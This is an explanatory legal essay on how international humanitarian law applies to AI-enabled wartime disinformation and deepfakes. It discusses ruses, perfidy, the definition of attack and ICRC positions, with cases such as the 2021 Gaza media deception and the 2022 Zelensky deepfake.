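# Does international humanitarian law restrict AI-enabled disinformation against civilians in war?

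## Why do many military lawyers regard most wartime propaganda as lawful?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, is the set of treaties and customary rules that limit how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It has no general ban on lying. Armies have always deceived each other, and governments at war have usually tried to mislead or discourage the other side's population. AI has made this cheaper, since a person with ordinary equipment can now produce a deepfake, which is video, images or audio in which AI makes someone seem to say or do something they did not.

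Many military lawyers regard most wartime propaganda as lawful because they look for a rule that forbids a given lie and, in most cases, find none. States wrote most of the relevant rules before the internet existed, and lawyers disagree about how far those rules cover disinformation, meaning false information spread on purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes and interprets international humanitarian law but cannot make it binding on states, stresses the limits. *Foghorns of war*, by ICRC legal advisers Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha (2023), denies that parties have a "carte blanche" for information operations, the use of information to influence or mislead an enemy or a civilian population.

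### What the law is and whom it binds

IHL applies once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. Separate rules govern whether a state may go to war. IHL binds the parties to the conflict, which may be states or organised armed groups that fight a state or one another. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with most of the rules discussed here, covers international conflicts, chiefly wars between states. A shorter set of treaty rules covers civil wars.

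*Disinformation and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Eifuku, 2024), a study from the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, takes as a premise that a false message can breach international humanitarian law (IHL) only if an organ of a party to the conflict sent it. A private person who posts invented atrocity stories may break a domestic statute, but the posts do not put a state in breach of IHL unless the state is responsible for them.

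The sources of the law also differ in weight. A treaty binds the states that have joined it, and the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. Custom consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, and it becomes important where a party has not ratified a key treaty, according to the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*. Military manuals rank below both treaties and custom. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* calls the Pentagon's manual "authoritative legal guidance" for the department's own personnel, but the manual binds no other state. *Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a teaching packet of extracts, says the manual reflects American views, not an international consensus.

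Much of the clearest language in favour of wartime propaganda comes from military manuals and *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the best-known expert restatement in this area, published in 2017, of how international law applies to cyber operations. Such restatements are not legally binding, and *Tallinn Manual 2.0* states that it represents only the opinion of the two groups of experts who drafted it. This language is therefore good evidence of what military lawyers think, but weaker evidence of what all states have accepted.

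### Ruses, attacks and silence

The argument begins with Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I, which states that ruses of war are not prohibited. It describes ruses as acts "intended to mislead an adversary or to induce him to act recklessly" and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Lettner's *Propaganda in Armed Conflict* therefore treats misinformation as a permissible ruse under the Protocol.

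Article 37(2) permits a ruse only if it infringes no other rule of international law that applies in armed conflict and is not perfidious. A perfidious act invites an enemy's trust in a legal protection in order to betray it. The first condition makes the provision somewhat circular, since a deception is a lawful ruse only if nothing else makes it unlawful. The provision therefore establishes little more than that falsehood is not unlawful in itself, and whether a particular deception is lawful depends on what the other rules forbid.

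Most of the rules that protect civilians from the fighting apply to attacks. A party may not direct attacks at civilians or launch indiscriminate ones, and the principle of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", in offence or in defence. A radio broadcast is not an act of violence in any ordinary sense. If it is not an attack, these rules do not restrict the commander who orders it, however many civilians hear and believe it.

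The CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law, explains that violent effects are enough to make an operation an attack, even if its means are peaceful, as when computer code makes a dam release its water. Rule 92 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes this approach, defining a cyber attack as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The manual classes psychological operations, like espionage, as non-violent. Eifuku reaches the same conclusion about disinformation in general, because it works on human cognition and has no physical force of its own.

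Rule 93 of the same manual covers distinction, the duty to tell civilians from military targets. Article 48 of the Protocol requires parties to direct their "operations", not merely their attacks, only against military objectives. Read literally, that would outlaw a leaflet for civilians. The manual's experts nevertheless concluded that leaflets and propaganda broadcasts are not prohibited, even when civilians are the intended audience. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations*, an article in Georgetown's law and technology review, extends the point to lies on Twitter. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocols supports the military lawyers' view, since it takes "operations" in Article 48 to mean military operations in which a party uses violence, as opposed to political or ideological campaigns.

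Many military lawyers regard propaganda as lawful unless a specific rule of international law prohibits it. They rely on the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that one may not presume restrictions on the independence of states. Lawyers usually shorten this to the maxim that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. On this view, anyone who claims that a broadcast was illegal has to identify the rule it broke.

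State practice also supports this view. Eifuku recounts that British and American agencies spread rumours throughout the Second World War. In one, secret weapons had defeated a German landing on the English coast in the autumn of 1940. In another, spread to German troops in Italy, the Italians were printing their own surrender leaflets because the Allies had not dropped enough of them. A third rumour, that exposure to Allied bombing causes infertility, was meant to distress enemy nationals generally, including civilians. Governments also deceive their own people. In 2022 Ukraine's government promoted the story of an unnamed fighter pilot who had shot down six Russian aircraft in thirty hours, and about two months later its air force conceded that the pilot was a legend. Eifuku thinks such stories may raise a problem under domestic law but not under international law.

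### What the manuals allow and where they stop

Germany's 1992 manual is unusually explicit in permitting "political and military propaganda by spreading even false information" to weaken the adversary's will to resist and to affect military discipline, for instance by encouraging desertion. The July 2023 update of the American Law of War Manual likewise treats ruses and propaganda as generally permissible.

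Neither the American manual nor the lawyers who rely on it treat every falsehood as lawful. The manual rules out propaganda that incites violations of the law of war, so a broadcast urging listeners to kill prisoners would be unlawful even though it is only speech. Costa Rica's official position on cyber operations also lists encouraging violations among the things IHL forbids. According to the Lieber Institute's *Propaganda in Armed Conflict*, no rule of international law prohibits propaganda as such, but propaganda can breach particular rules through its content or the way a party delivers it. One example it gives is the circulation, by both Russia and Ukraine, of images and interviews of captured soldiers, whom the law protects.

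Norway's military manual goes further than the others. Eifuku reports that, under this manual, psychological warfare is illegal if, for instance, a party deceives civilians in order to get them hurt. The manual was written by a state for its own officers, so the disagreement is not simply between soldiers and humanitarians.

Hitoshi Nasu, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, applies the permissive reading to AI in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*. Nasu thinks deliberately spreading a deepfake is unlikely to be an attack. On this view, it is unlawful if it amounts to perfidy or is a threat of violence meant primarily to terrorise civilians, and is otherwise a ruse. Nasu treats deepfakes as a better tool for an old method and applies the existing legal categories to them unchanged.

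Eifuku notes that a lie that breaks no rule of armed conflict may still be ethically unacceptable. According to *Collateral Deception*, an article in the *RUSI Journal*, however, existing ethical frameworks for military deception deal mainly with combatants and offer little guidance when civilians are involved.

### Gaza, May 2021

Nasu's example of a modern ruse comes from the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Just after midnight on 14 May, the Israeli military told the media that its "air and ground troops are currently attacking in the Gaza Strip". Israel had called up thousands of reservists the day before and massed troops at the border. Several large news organisations reported a ground invasion. No invasion had taken place, and the military issued a clarification hours later.

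The Associated Press' *Israeli military accused of using media to trick Hamas* (2021) reports that Israeli military correspondents believed the news sent Hamas fighters running to defensive positions in a network of tunnels, which 160 aircraft then bombed for forty minutes. Or Heller of Israel's Channel 13 called it a manipulation and denied that the army had lied. But a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal* said that the spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Conricus, had told her directly that there were ground troops in Gaza. The New York Times' *A Press Corps Deceived, and the Gaza Invasion That Wasn’t* adds that the Hebrew version of the statement, issued a few minutes before the English one, lacked the ambiguous word "in".

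The military denied planning any deception. Conricus blamed an "internal miscommunication", and Israel Hayom's *Israel denies claims it used media to misdirect Hamas* (2021) reported the denial. Hamas did not comment, and the Associated Press could not confirm the reports about the tunnels or the number of dead. The case is therefore useful mainly as a hypothetical about whether the deception would have been lawful if it had been deliberate.

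On the permissive reading, the statement was fairly clearly lawful. It was aimed at fighters, did not invite them to trust in any legal protection, and did not itself injure anyone. The bombing was an attack subject to the rules on distinction and proportionality, but those rules would have applied in the same way if the army had said nothing. Using the press changes little, since the 1987 commentary already accepted that a party may deceive the enemy through public means of communication.

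The analysis leaves out the other people who heard the report. Earlier ground incursions had brought widespread destruction and heavy casualties to Gaza, so news of another one was frightening for residents and might have led some to flee. *Should States Use Social Media to Warn Civilians in Armed Conflict* describes the tension that arises when armies warn civilians of danger on the same platforms where they try to deceive the enemy. Peter Lerner, a former Israeli military spokesman, doubted that the military had lied intentionally but thought the damage was done regardless. "Your currency is credibility," he told the Associated Press. Civilians may ignore the next warning from an army that has lost its credibility, and neither Article 37 nor Article 49 requires the army to take that risk into account.

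### Does a licence to mislead "an adversary" cover civilians?

In Gaza, the deception was aimed at fighters. Article 37(2) offers weaker support for deceiving civilians, because it refers to misleading "an adversary". In *Liar's war* (2021), Eian Katz, a lawyer with the American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights, observes that IHL texts use "enemy" in phrases such as "enemy civilians", whereas "adversary" belongs more narrowly to a military context. His larger objection is that disinformation can expose civilians to revenge attacks, distort the information they need to obtain food and medical care, and cause severe mental suffering. He argues that such grave harms do not fit a category that developed around tricks between armies.

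The textual argument is good but not conclusive. The same Protocol defines attacks as violence "against the adversary" and then forbids attacks against civilians, which would make little sense if "adversary" could never include them. The military lawyers also have a reply that does not depend on the word's meaning. Even if Article 37(2) covers only deception of armed forces, lies to civilians are not prohibited merely because they fall outside the definition of a ruse. Under the *Lotus* maxim, states may do what international law does not prohibit. Katz's point still weakens the lawyers' position, because a lawyer who advises that a campaign of lies to civilians is lawful can no longer cite the treaty's express approval and has to rely on the absence of a ban.

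Katz then looks for bans and finds what he calls a patchwork. He concedes that disinformation is in principle unlikely to count as an attack. He also accepts that where a lie merely gives third parties a motive for violence, its link to the violence is too weak to make the liar responsible. Incitement requires both an intent that others commit the incited acts and a likelihood that they will, and Katz thinks that slander of an ethnic group, however provocative, does not by itself make those acts likely enough.

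His stronger example is a party that falsely announces that aid supplies are poisoned, so that hungry people who cannot test the flour refuse to eat it. France holds that a cyber operation is an attack if it leaves an object unable to serve its purpose, even without physical damage, and one could try to extend that view to flour nobody dares to eat. Eifuku rejects the extension because the flour is unchanged and the loss exists only in people's minds. But Eifuku agrees with Katz that the lie may breach the ban on starving civilians as a method of warfare, which does not require an attack. People who believe their flour is poisoned go as hungry as they would if it had burned. The concession is important because Eifuku otherwise accepts most of the permissive reading, and it shows that a lie may be unlawful even if it is not an attack.

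### The minefield

The threshold for treating disinformation as an attack is less settled than it seems. Suppose a party sends fleeing civilians a false evacuation route that leads into a minefield. Eifuku finds it hard to call this message an attack, because the law requires a direct causal link between act and injury. He would make an exception only where practically any sensible person who received the message would have walked into the mines. Tilman Rodenhäuser of the ICRC, whom Eifuku cites, also considers the directness of the link crucial, and notes that very few states or experts have taken a position on it.

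Eifuku's test seems too strict. The test in Rule 92 is what a planner could reasonably expect, and a planner who sends families towards mines expects some of them to die. Some recipients will distrust the message, so fewer will die, but it is still reasonable to expect deaths. Even on his own test, Eifuku thinks the message may breach the general protection that Article 51(1) gives civilians against dangers arising from military operations. The Georgetown article reports that Russia did something similar in Ukraine, spreading disinformation about evacuation times and routes and thereby increasing the number of casualties.

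### When fear counts as injury

Most disinformation directly affects the mind rather than the body, so whether it can be an attack depends on whether mental harm can count as injury. The Tallinn Manual's commentary on Rule 92 says that, given the law's humanitarian purposes, it is reasonable to extend the definition of an attack to cover severe mental suffering that is tantamount to injury. Under that reading, a deepfake campaign vicious enough to make people ill could count as an attack.

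Eifuku looks to Japanese criminal law for a test of when mental harm counts as injury. Japanese courts accept that a person can injure another without touching them. In one case, the accused played radios and alarm clocks at a neighbour until she developed chronic headaches and sleep disorders. But the Supreme Court counts mental harm as injury only where lasting symptoms meet medical criteria, so temporary distress or stress is not enough. Eifuku finds it difficult to imagine disinformation that causes a mental disorder, and knows of no example.

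The high bar is sensible, because if ordinary fear counted as injury, news of any advancing army would be an attack on everyone who heard it. The claim that disinformation could never clear the bar is much weaker, because it is a prediction about psychology based on a lack of known cases. Convincing fake footage of a captured or dying person, sent to their family, might clear it. Katz suggests relying instead on the war crime of wilfully causing great suffering, which does not depend on the definition of attack. Still, the Tallinn extension is one sentence of expert commentary, and a military lawyer may decline to follow it without contradicting any treaty.

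### A gap, or a choice?

Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann object to the framework as a whole. In Just Security's *Protecting the Information Space in Times of Armed Conflict*, they trace the permissive assumption to the law's traditional focus on physical effects and argue that the scale and reach of disinformation today are reason to revisit it. In the longer journal version, *Protecting the global information space in times of armed conflict* (2021), they ask whether the existing rules provide the protection civilians now need.

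Michael Schmitt, the general editor of the Tallinn Manual, explains this focus in a 2019 article that the journal version quotes. The law's drafters concentrated on methods of warfare that kill and destroy because the threat to civilians came overwhelmingly from these, and they wanted to protect civilians as far as possible without depriving states of essential military operations. On that account, the law's silence about propaganda results from a bargain that only states can reopen. Lawyers who take the permissive view can add that anyone who calls for an assumption to be revisited admits that it currently holds.

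That reply works against the general claim that the law must have changed because the technology has, but it is weaker against duties already in the treaty that do not mention attacks. Article 57(1) requires parties conducting military operations to take constant care to spare civilians. Nasu accepts that this duty covers a deepfake used as part of a military operation. Citing the American manual, he describes it as a duty of diligence that requires commanders to consider possible harm to civilians and reduce it where feasible. They may then go ahead, but a commander who never considered what a false broadcast would do to the civilians who heard it would have failed in that duty.

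## What limits does the ICRC say the law already sets?

ICRC lawyers Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha agree with the military lawyers that IHL has no provision protecting "the truth" or democratic processes, and that freedom of expression is a matter for human rights law. They also accept that parties may try to influence civilians and may even incite them to oppose one side in the war. They dispute only the conclusion that information operations therefore have no legal limits. Several rules protect people's lives and dignity, and a party can break them with a message. These rules bind armed groups as well as states.

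Wen Zhou, another ICRC legal adviser, wrote in 2026 that AI-generated content raises the risk to civilians because it spreads faster and in greater volume, but that the same legal framework applies whatever the means of communication.

### Why "harmful information" can be true

The ICRC prefers the term "harmful information" to "disinformation". The ICRC's *Harmful information* defines it as any type of information that, when it spreads, can cause or trigger harm to people affected by armed conflict. The term covers disinformation, hate speech, misinformation (false information that people share believing it is true) and "malinformation" (true information spread with malicious intent). The ICRC looks at how the information affects people's lives, safety and dignity, and the ICRC's own security and access, and does not usually ask whether the information is true.

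This is a sensible test for an organisation that delivers aid. Publishing a suspected collaborator's home address may get a family killed, even if the address is accurate.

But the term "harmful information" covers much more than IHL prohibits. If a frightened neighbour passes on a rumour that a road is safe, and someone who believes it drives into shellfire, the rumour was harmful information. Yet the neighbour is not a party to the conflict and has broken no rule of IHL. The ICRC lists information spread in violation of IHL as only one of several kinds of harmful information, so it can call a story harmful without meaning that it is unlawful.

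### Encouraging violations

The broadest legal limit is that a party may not encourage others to violate IHL. This limit comes from the duty to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha explain that the duty covers a party's armed forces and anyone else acting on its instructions or under its control. Its political and military leaders therefore may not order or encourage violations by their own side.

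The International Court of Justice extended the duty in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had given them a manual on psychological operations that included advice on "neutralizing" selected judges and officials. The Court held that a state must not encourage people or groups engaged in a conflict to violate the minimum humanitarian rules for civil wars. The Court said it mattered whether the unlawful acts were "likely or foreseeable" in the circumstances. It found that the United States had encouraged such acts by distributing the manual, but it did not attribute the Contras' own acts to the United States.

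That last distinction matters for disinformation because it means the encouragement was wrongful in itself, without proof that the United States controlled the people who did the killing. A rule that required proof linking a particular killing to a particular post would rarely apply, because such links are usually very hard to trace.

Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha apply the Court's finding to all of IHL, although the Court was dealing with the minimum rules. This is a small step, since the Court derived the duty from general principles and the American manual already prohibits propaganda that incites violations. They conclude that a party may not use digital platforms to encourage violence against civilians or against wounded, sick or detained soldiers.

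An AI system that produces thousands of versions of a call to kill villagers is an easy case. Invented footage of villagers torturing a prisoner is harder, because it contains no call to act. Katz considered a lie that merely supplies a motive for violence too remote from it. The Nicaragua judgment gives slight support for treating such footage as encouragement, since a party that circulates it where militias are already killing villagers can foresee the result. But the Court was considering a text that gave explicit advice, and the judgment leaves open whether a provocation becomes encouragement when its consequences are foreseeable enough.

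### Exposing prisoners

Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires parties to protect prisoners of war against "insults and public curiosity". The Fourth Convention gives similar protection to civilians in enemy hands. The drafters wanted to stop captors from parading prisoners through the streets.

Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha apply the rule to photographs, recordings of interrogations, private letters and text messages. They say it protects the prisoner's dignity, the prisoner's safety during captivity and after release, and the safety of the family at home. These reasons hold even when the material is genuine, as it often is. The rule is the clearest example of a limit that applies whether or not the material is false.

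A deepfake that shows a real prisoner confessing to a massacre would presumably also break Article 13, because it would endanger the prisoner and their family just as a genuine recording would. Article 13 would not cover a deepfake of an invented soldier, even if it deceived many people, because it exposes no real person.

### Obstructing humanitarian work

Under Articles 70 and 71 of Additional Protocol I, parties must facilitate impartial relief operations and must respect and protect the people who carry them out. The ICRC regards the same duties as customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol.

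Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha derive two limits from these duties. First, a party that spreads lies to obstruct relief is interfering with work it must facilitate. Second, a party fails to respect aid workers if it can expect its campaign to lead to violence against them, for instance by stirring up anger about their work. Criticism remains lawful, even when it is angry, and the two lawyers say people must be able to call out misconduct and misuse of funds.

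They word the first limit cautiously, calling such disinformation "difficult to reconcile with IHL". The caution is appropriate because the duty to facilitate relief begins only once the parties concerned have agreed to the operation, and they keep a right of control over it. Still, this limit provides a second legal ground for objecting to the lie about poisoned flour, in addition to the ban on starving civilians that Katz and Eifuku relied on. If the flour came from a humanitarian organisation and a party invented the poison to keep people away from it, the party would be obstructing relief even if everyone found food elsewhere.

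### Recruitment

Article 51 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power from using "pressure or propaganda" to get protected persons, mainly civilians in the occupied territory who are not its own nationals, to enlist voluntarily. Treaties on armed conflict rarely ban propaganda by name, and this ban covers truthful recruitment material as well as deceptive material.

The ICRC also regards propaganda aimed at recruiting children into armed forces as unlawful. Article 77(2) of Additional Protocol I forbids parties to recruit children under fifteen, and a later protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child adds stricter limits. The ICRC's July 2026 working paper, *Preventing ICT threats to civilian populations in times of armed conflict*, reports that parties have used social media and messaging apps to recruit children in recent conflicts. (ICT stands for information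 and communication technologies.) Online communities let recruiters contact more children more quickly, and a child with a smartphone can take part in a cyber operation without going near an armed group.

The ICRC also lists the ban on threats of violence aimed at terrorising civilians, which Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha think could extend to some false air-raid alarms.

### Does constant care cover a broadcast?

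The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) could apply more broadly than any of these limits, because it does not depend on what a message contains. But it applies only "in the conduct of military operations", so its scope depends on whether an information operation counts as a military operation.

The first argument for applying Article 57(1) to information operations comes from how states define them. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha define them as the use of information-related capabilities "during military operations" to influence adversaries or civilians, and cite similar definitions from China, France and the United States. A state that uses such a definition will find it awkward to argue that Article 57(1) does not cover its information operations.

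The 1987 commentary supports the opposing view, because it reads "operations" in Article 48 narrowly. It reads Article 57 somewhat more broadly, as covering activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". That wording would include a false announcement timed to drive fighters into tunnels before an air raid, but not obviously a year of demoralising deepfakes from a foreign ministry or a private contractor.

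This middle reading seems the most faithful to the text, but it has the odd result that an officer who coordinates a single lie with an air strike owes civilians more care than an agency that deceives them every day for a year.

### Advice from the Global Advisory Board

Between 2021 and 2023, the ICRC convened a Global Advisory Board on digital threats in armed conflict. According to the ICRC's *Protecting Civilians Against Digital Threats During Armed Conflict*, its president chaired the board, which brought together 18 leaders and experts from law, the military, policy, technology and security. They included Xiaodong Lee, founder of China's Fuxi Institution and vice chairman of the Internet Society of China, and Johanna Weaver, who directed the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University.

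Harmful information was one of four areas that the board's final report mainly addressed. The others were cyber operations, the involvement of civilians, hackers and technology companies in conflict, and digital threats to humanitarian organisations. The board set out four principles:

- Anyone who carries out digital operations linked to an armed conflict must stay within international law, above all IHL.
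- Governments and others have to put money and effort into the laws, policies and procedures that shield civilians from digital threats.
- Leaders, whether political or military, should make the safety of civilians their focus.
- All those concerned should work together to use digital technology for the protection of civilians.

The board added 25 recommendations, which cover harmful information along with the other digital threats. It asks belligerents to ensure respect for international law and show restraint in their military operations. It asks technology companies to stop people from abusing their platforms and to help keep civilians safe. Other recommendations concern states and humanitarian organisations.

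The request to technology companies goes beyond the legal rules above, since most of them bind the parties to a conflict and a social media company is usually not a party. Weaver said it was now for decision-makers in governments and the private sector to take up the recommendations. The report is advice to the ICRC and creates no obligations. The ICRC's journal published a notice of the report in 2024, with a disclaimer that the views did not necessarily reflect those of the ICRC.

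### How far have states followed?

States, which unlike advisers can change the law, have moved some way towards the ICRC's position. In October 2024 they joined Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations in adopting the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's resolution *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024), which lists rules that protect civilians against risks from ICT activities. These include the bans on encouraging violations and on terrorising civilians, and the obligation to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations, which closely follows Article 57(1).

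The resolution is weaker support than the list suggests. "ICT activities" include both hacking a power station and posting a fake video, so a government can accept that Article 57(1) protects civilians from such hacking without accepting that it protects them from fake videos. The word "disinformation" appears once, in a preamble passage about campaigns against humanitarian organisations. States also recorded a "diversity of views" on how IHL applies to ICT activities and called for further study. A lawyer who holds the permissive view could support the whole resolution. Tilman Rodenhäuser, in *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*, calls its adoption a landmark but "only the first step".

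In *Digital transformation, its use and impact in the context of IHL-related activities*, the EU and its member states pledge to confirm in international forums that they respect their IHL obligations in "cyber or information operations". In doing so, they accept that such obligations exist, but the pledge does not specify them. Some governments have been more specific, as Costa Rica was about encouraging violations.

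The largest current effort is the Global IHL Initiative, which Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched with the ICRC in 2024. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland led its work on ICT with the ICRC and published a first draft of their conclusions on 1 April 2026. In an account of the discussions, Zhou mentions content that incites violence, terrorises civilians, exposes detainees to public curiosity or undermines trust in medical and humanitarian services. These categories nearly match the ICRC's own list. Zhou does not claim to give definitive answers on the issues.

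The initiative's guidance appeared on 3 November 2026. The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) describes the guidance's purpose as turning political commitment into action. The ICRC had earlier told states that the document on ICT would help them implement their existing obligations. Such guidance can persuade a government that an existing rule covers fake broadcasts, but it cannot create a new prohibition on them.

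On 7 December 2026 a conference in Jordan adopted a political declaration on behalf of all 133 states that have joined the Global IHL Initiative, according to the ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026). The initiative's *Humanity in war* had counted 118 states in mid-August. In the declaration, the states renew their promise to treat compliance with IHL as a political priority in every conflict, whoever is fighting. *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that they called for action to reject dehumanising rhetoric and hate speech, and affirmed that military AI must remain under human control. Xinhua's report does not mention disinformation. It says the states see the main problem as implementation, not a lack of legal protections, which suggests little support for a new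 treaty on wartime disinformation.

The ICRC has also been selective about where it raises harmful information. Its July 2026 working paper for a United Nations forum on ICT security describes six digital threats, and none of them is harmful information as such. The section on child recruitment overlaps with the topic, but the section on AI covers cyber operations, not synthetic media. The ICRC may have judged that governments that disagree about free speech were unlikely to agree on harmful information in that forum.

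The ICRC is still pursuing the subject, however. A month earlier, *Building the Movement's strategic and operational preparedness to address harmful information* (2026) was entirely about harmful information. It is a draft resolution for the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's assembly by the ICRC, the IFRC (the federation of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies) and the Swiss Red Cross. A background document by the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2026) proposes making harmful information a main item at the next International Conference, where states also vote.

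### Lies that none of the rules reach

The ICRC's list can be criticised because it covers incitement, exposure and obstruction but leaves out a great deal of ordinary deception. For example, a network of AI-generated newsreaders might falsely tell a population every night that its army has collapsed and its leaders have fled with the treasury. People might then sell their homes at a loss, and nurses might abandon hospitals that need them. Unless the duty of constant care applies, this campaign is probably lawful, because it does not encourage a war crime, expose a prisoner or obstruct a relief convoy.

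One of the ICRC's examples of harm is misleading information about the fate of missing people, which can hinder the search for them and prolong their families' suffering. Here too, no rule on the ICRC's list of limits clearly forbids a party to invent such information.

One of the ICRC's two answers is about interpretation. In its 2024 report on challenges to IHL, it complains that states have spent decades adopting "expedient interpretations" that preserve their freedom to kill and detain, and it warns against reading the rules in ways that weaken protection as societies digitalise. This argument is fair where a rule is ambiguous, as Article 57(1) is, but it does not help with a lie that no rule addresses.

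The other answer is that law is only part of the response. The ICRC also holds confidential talks with parties that spread harmful information, and works with communities to help people protect themselves. This answer effectively concedes the criticism, which is consistent with what Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha say at the outset about IHL and the truth.

### The free-expression objection

Other critics worry that the ICRC's vocabulary covers too much. If "harmful information" includes true information, a government at war could use the term to justify suppressing accurate news. ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, insists in *Clearing the Fog of War* (2024) that armed conflict "cannot serve as a pretext to justify censorship". It argues that free expression protects civilians and that atrocities proliferate where parties impede it. A United Nations report on disinformation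 in armed conflict notes that social media spread propaganda and hate speech but also give people life-saving information. A government that blocks a platform to stop lies also cuts off that information.

The ICRC replies that its approach must not limit fundamental rights or people's access to information, and that criticism of humanitarian organisations can be legitimate. The objection also largely doesn't apply to the legal limits themselves, because they mainly restrict what the parties to a conflict may spread and do not give governments a general power to remove what journalists or residents post. Preventing images of prisoners from circulating comes closest to such a power, but its purpose is to protect identifiable people.

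The objection is stronger when applied to the term "harmful information". The ICRC counts damage to its own access and operations as a form of harm, and says that genuine criticism can sometimes give rise to harmful information, so it is partly judging its own case. A defence ministry could cite the ICRC's definition, without the safeguards, to justify blocking an accurate report of its army's losses. The ICRC could reduce that risk by saying, whenever it calls information harmful, whether it thinks anyone has broken the law.

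## Is a deepfake of an enemy leader or a fake surrender order perfidy?

A deepfake of an enemy leader or a fake surrender order is usually not perfidy. Perfidy requires betraying an enemy's trust in a protection that IHL gives. A fake video of a president telling his army to surrender deceives soldiers about what their president wants, and no rule of IHL protects them from that. By contrast, pretending to surrender in order to draw soldiers into an ambush is perfidy, because the trick works only on soldiers who obey the rule against shooting people who surrender.

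### The elements of perfidy

Article 37(1) of Additional Protocol I contains the prohibition. The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), divides it into four elements:

- an act that invites the confidence of an adversary
- an intent to betray that confidence
- a specific protection under international law, which the confidence concerns
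- the death or injury of an adversary, to which the Protocol adds capture

The adversary may believe that the law protects him or that it obliges him to spare someone else. Article 37(1) gives examples of both kinds, including pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

States disagree about whether the customary rule covers capture. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a worked legal exercise on deception in cyber operations, reports that the United States thinks it does not, while the ICRC thinks it does. Most of the experts behind the 2013 manual agreed with the United States, partly because neither the Hague Regulations of 1907 nor the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, mentions capture. The Rome Statute's crime covers only killing or wounding, so a trick that leads only to capture can breach the Protocol without being a war crime that the Court could try.

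The deception must also be the proximate cause of the harm, which the manual's experts took to mean that the deceivers could foresee the harm. In their example, the senders of a fake email invite enemy officers to meet a Red Cross delegate, planning to ambush them. On the way, the officers' vehicle hits a mine that the senders knew nothing about. This is not perfidy, but it would have been if the ambush had killed someone.

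### Zelensky tells his soldiers to lay down their arms

On 16 March 2022 hackers placed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news website. In the video, which lasted about a minute, he appeared to tell his soldiers to stop fighting and surrender. According to Michigan Public (2022), officials had been warning of such fakes for weeks, and it was not clear who had made this one. The Independent's *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president* reports that the hackers also got it into a news broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24. Zelensky replied with a real video advising the Russians to lay down their arms and go home. The fake was crude, and Hetzner and Kahn (2022) judged in *Fortune* that it fooled nobody.

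Suppose the Russian armed forces made the deepfake and some soldiers believed it. The best argument for perfidy is that a soldier who lays down his arms expects the enemy not to shoot him, which is a protection under IHL. But if the Russians take him prisoner and treat him properly, he receives the protection he expected, and nobody has betrayed his confidence in it. The US Army applied the same reasoning to an older trick in its 1956 field manual, *FM 27-10*, which called it "a perfectly proper ruse" for a small force to induce a larger one to surrender by telling it that it is surrounded.

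A fake surrender video becomes perfidy if its makers plan to shoot the soldiers as they come out with their hands up, because they would be inviting trust in a legal protection in order to betray it. The shooting would be unlawful even without the video, since IHL forbids killing people who have surrendered.

The actual video also had no result, if Hetzner and Kahn are right that it fooled nobody. A more convincing version might have helped the Russians take prisoners, but on this analysis they would have done so by a ruse rather than perfidy.

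More recent fakes are even further from perfidy. The website gen-ai.news reports in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) that videos of two members of parliament appearing to call for surrender and peace talks drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. A lawmaker's appeal for talks gives a soldier no reason to think the enemy is no longer allowed to shoot at him.

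### Why bogus orders are ruses

Suppose the fake president sends a brigade to the wrong bridge, where enemy artillery is waiting, instead of telling it to surrender. Many soldiers die, which is the result that perfidy requires, but the deception is still a ruse. Rule 123 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* permits ruses and, as quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*, lists "bogus orders purporting to have been issued by the enemy commander" among them. The 2013 edition had the same item and cited *FM 27-10*, where the Army had used almost the same words.

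This is not perfidy because the deception does not invite the soldiers to rely on a protection under IHL. They know they are lawful targets before, during and after the move. The enemy has abused their trust in their own chain of command, which IHL does not guarantee.

The CCDCOE exercise reaches the same conclusion about a hacked tracking system. One army swaps the symbols for the two sides on its enemy's screens, so that the enemy's pilots hold their fire and their comrades on the ground die. This is not perfidy, because IHL gives armed forces no protection against fire from their own side. The swap may break a separate rule against improper use of the enemy's flags, insignia and uniforms, but lawyers disagree about whether that rule covers symbols on a screen. If it does, a deepfake of a general in full uniform might break it too.

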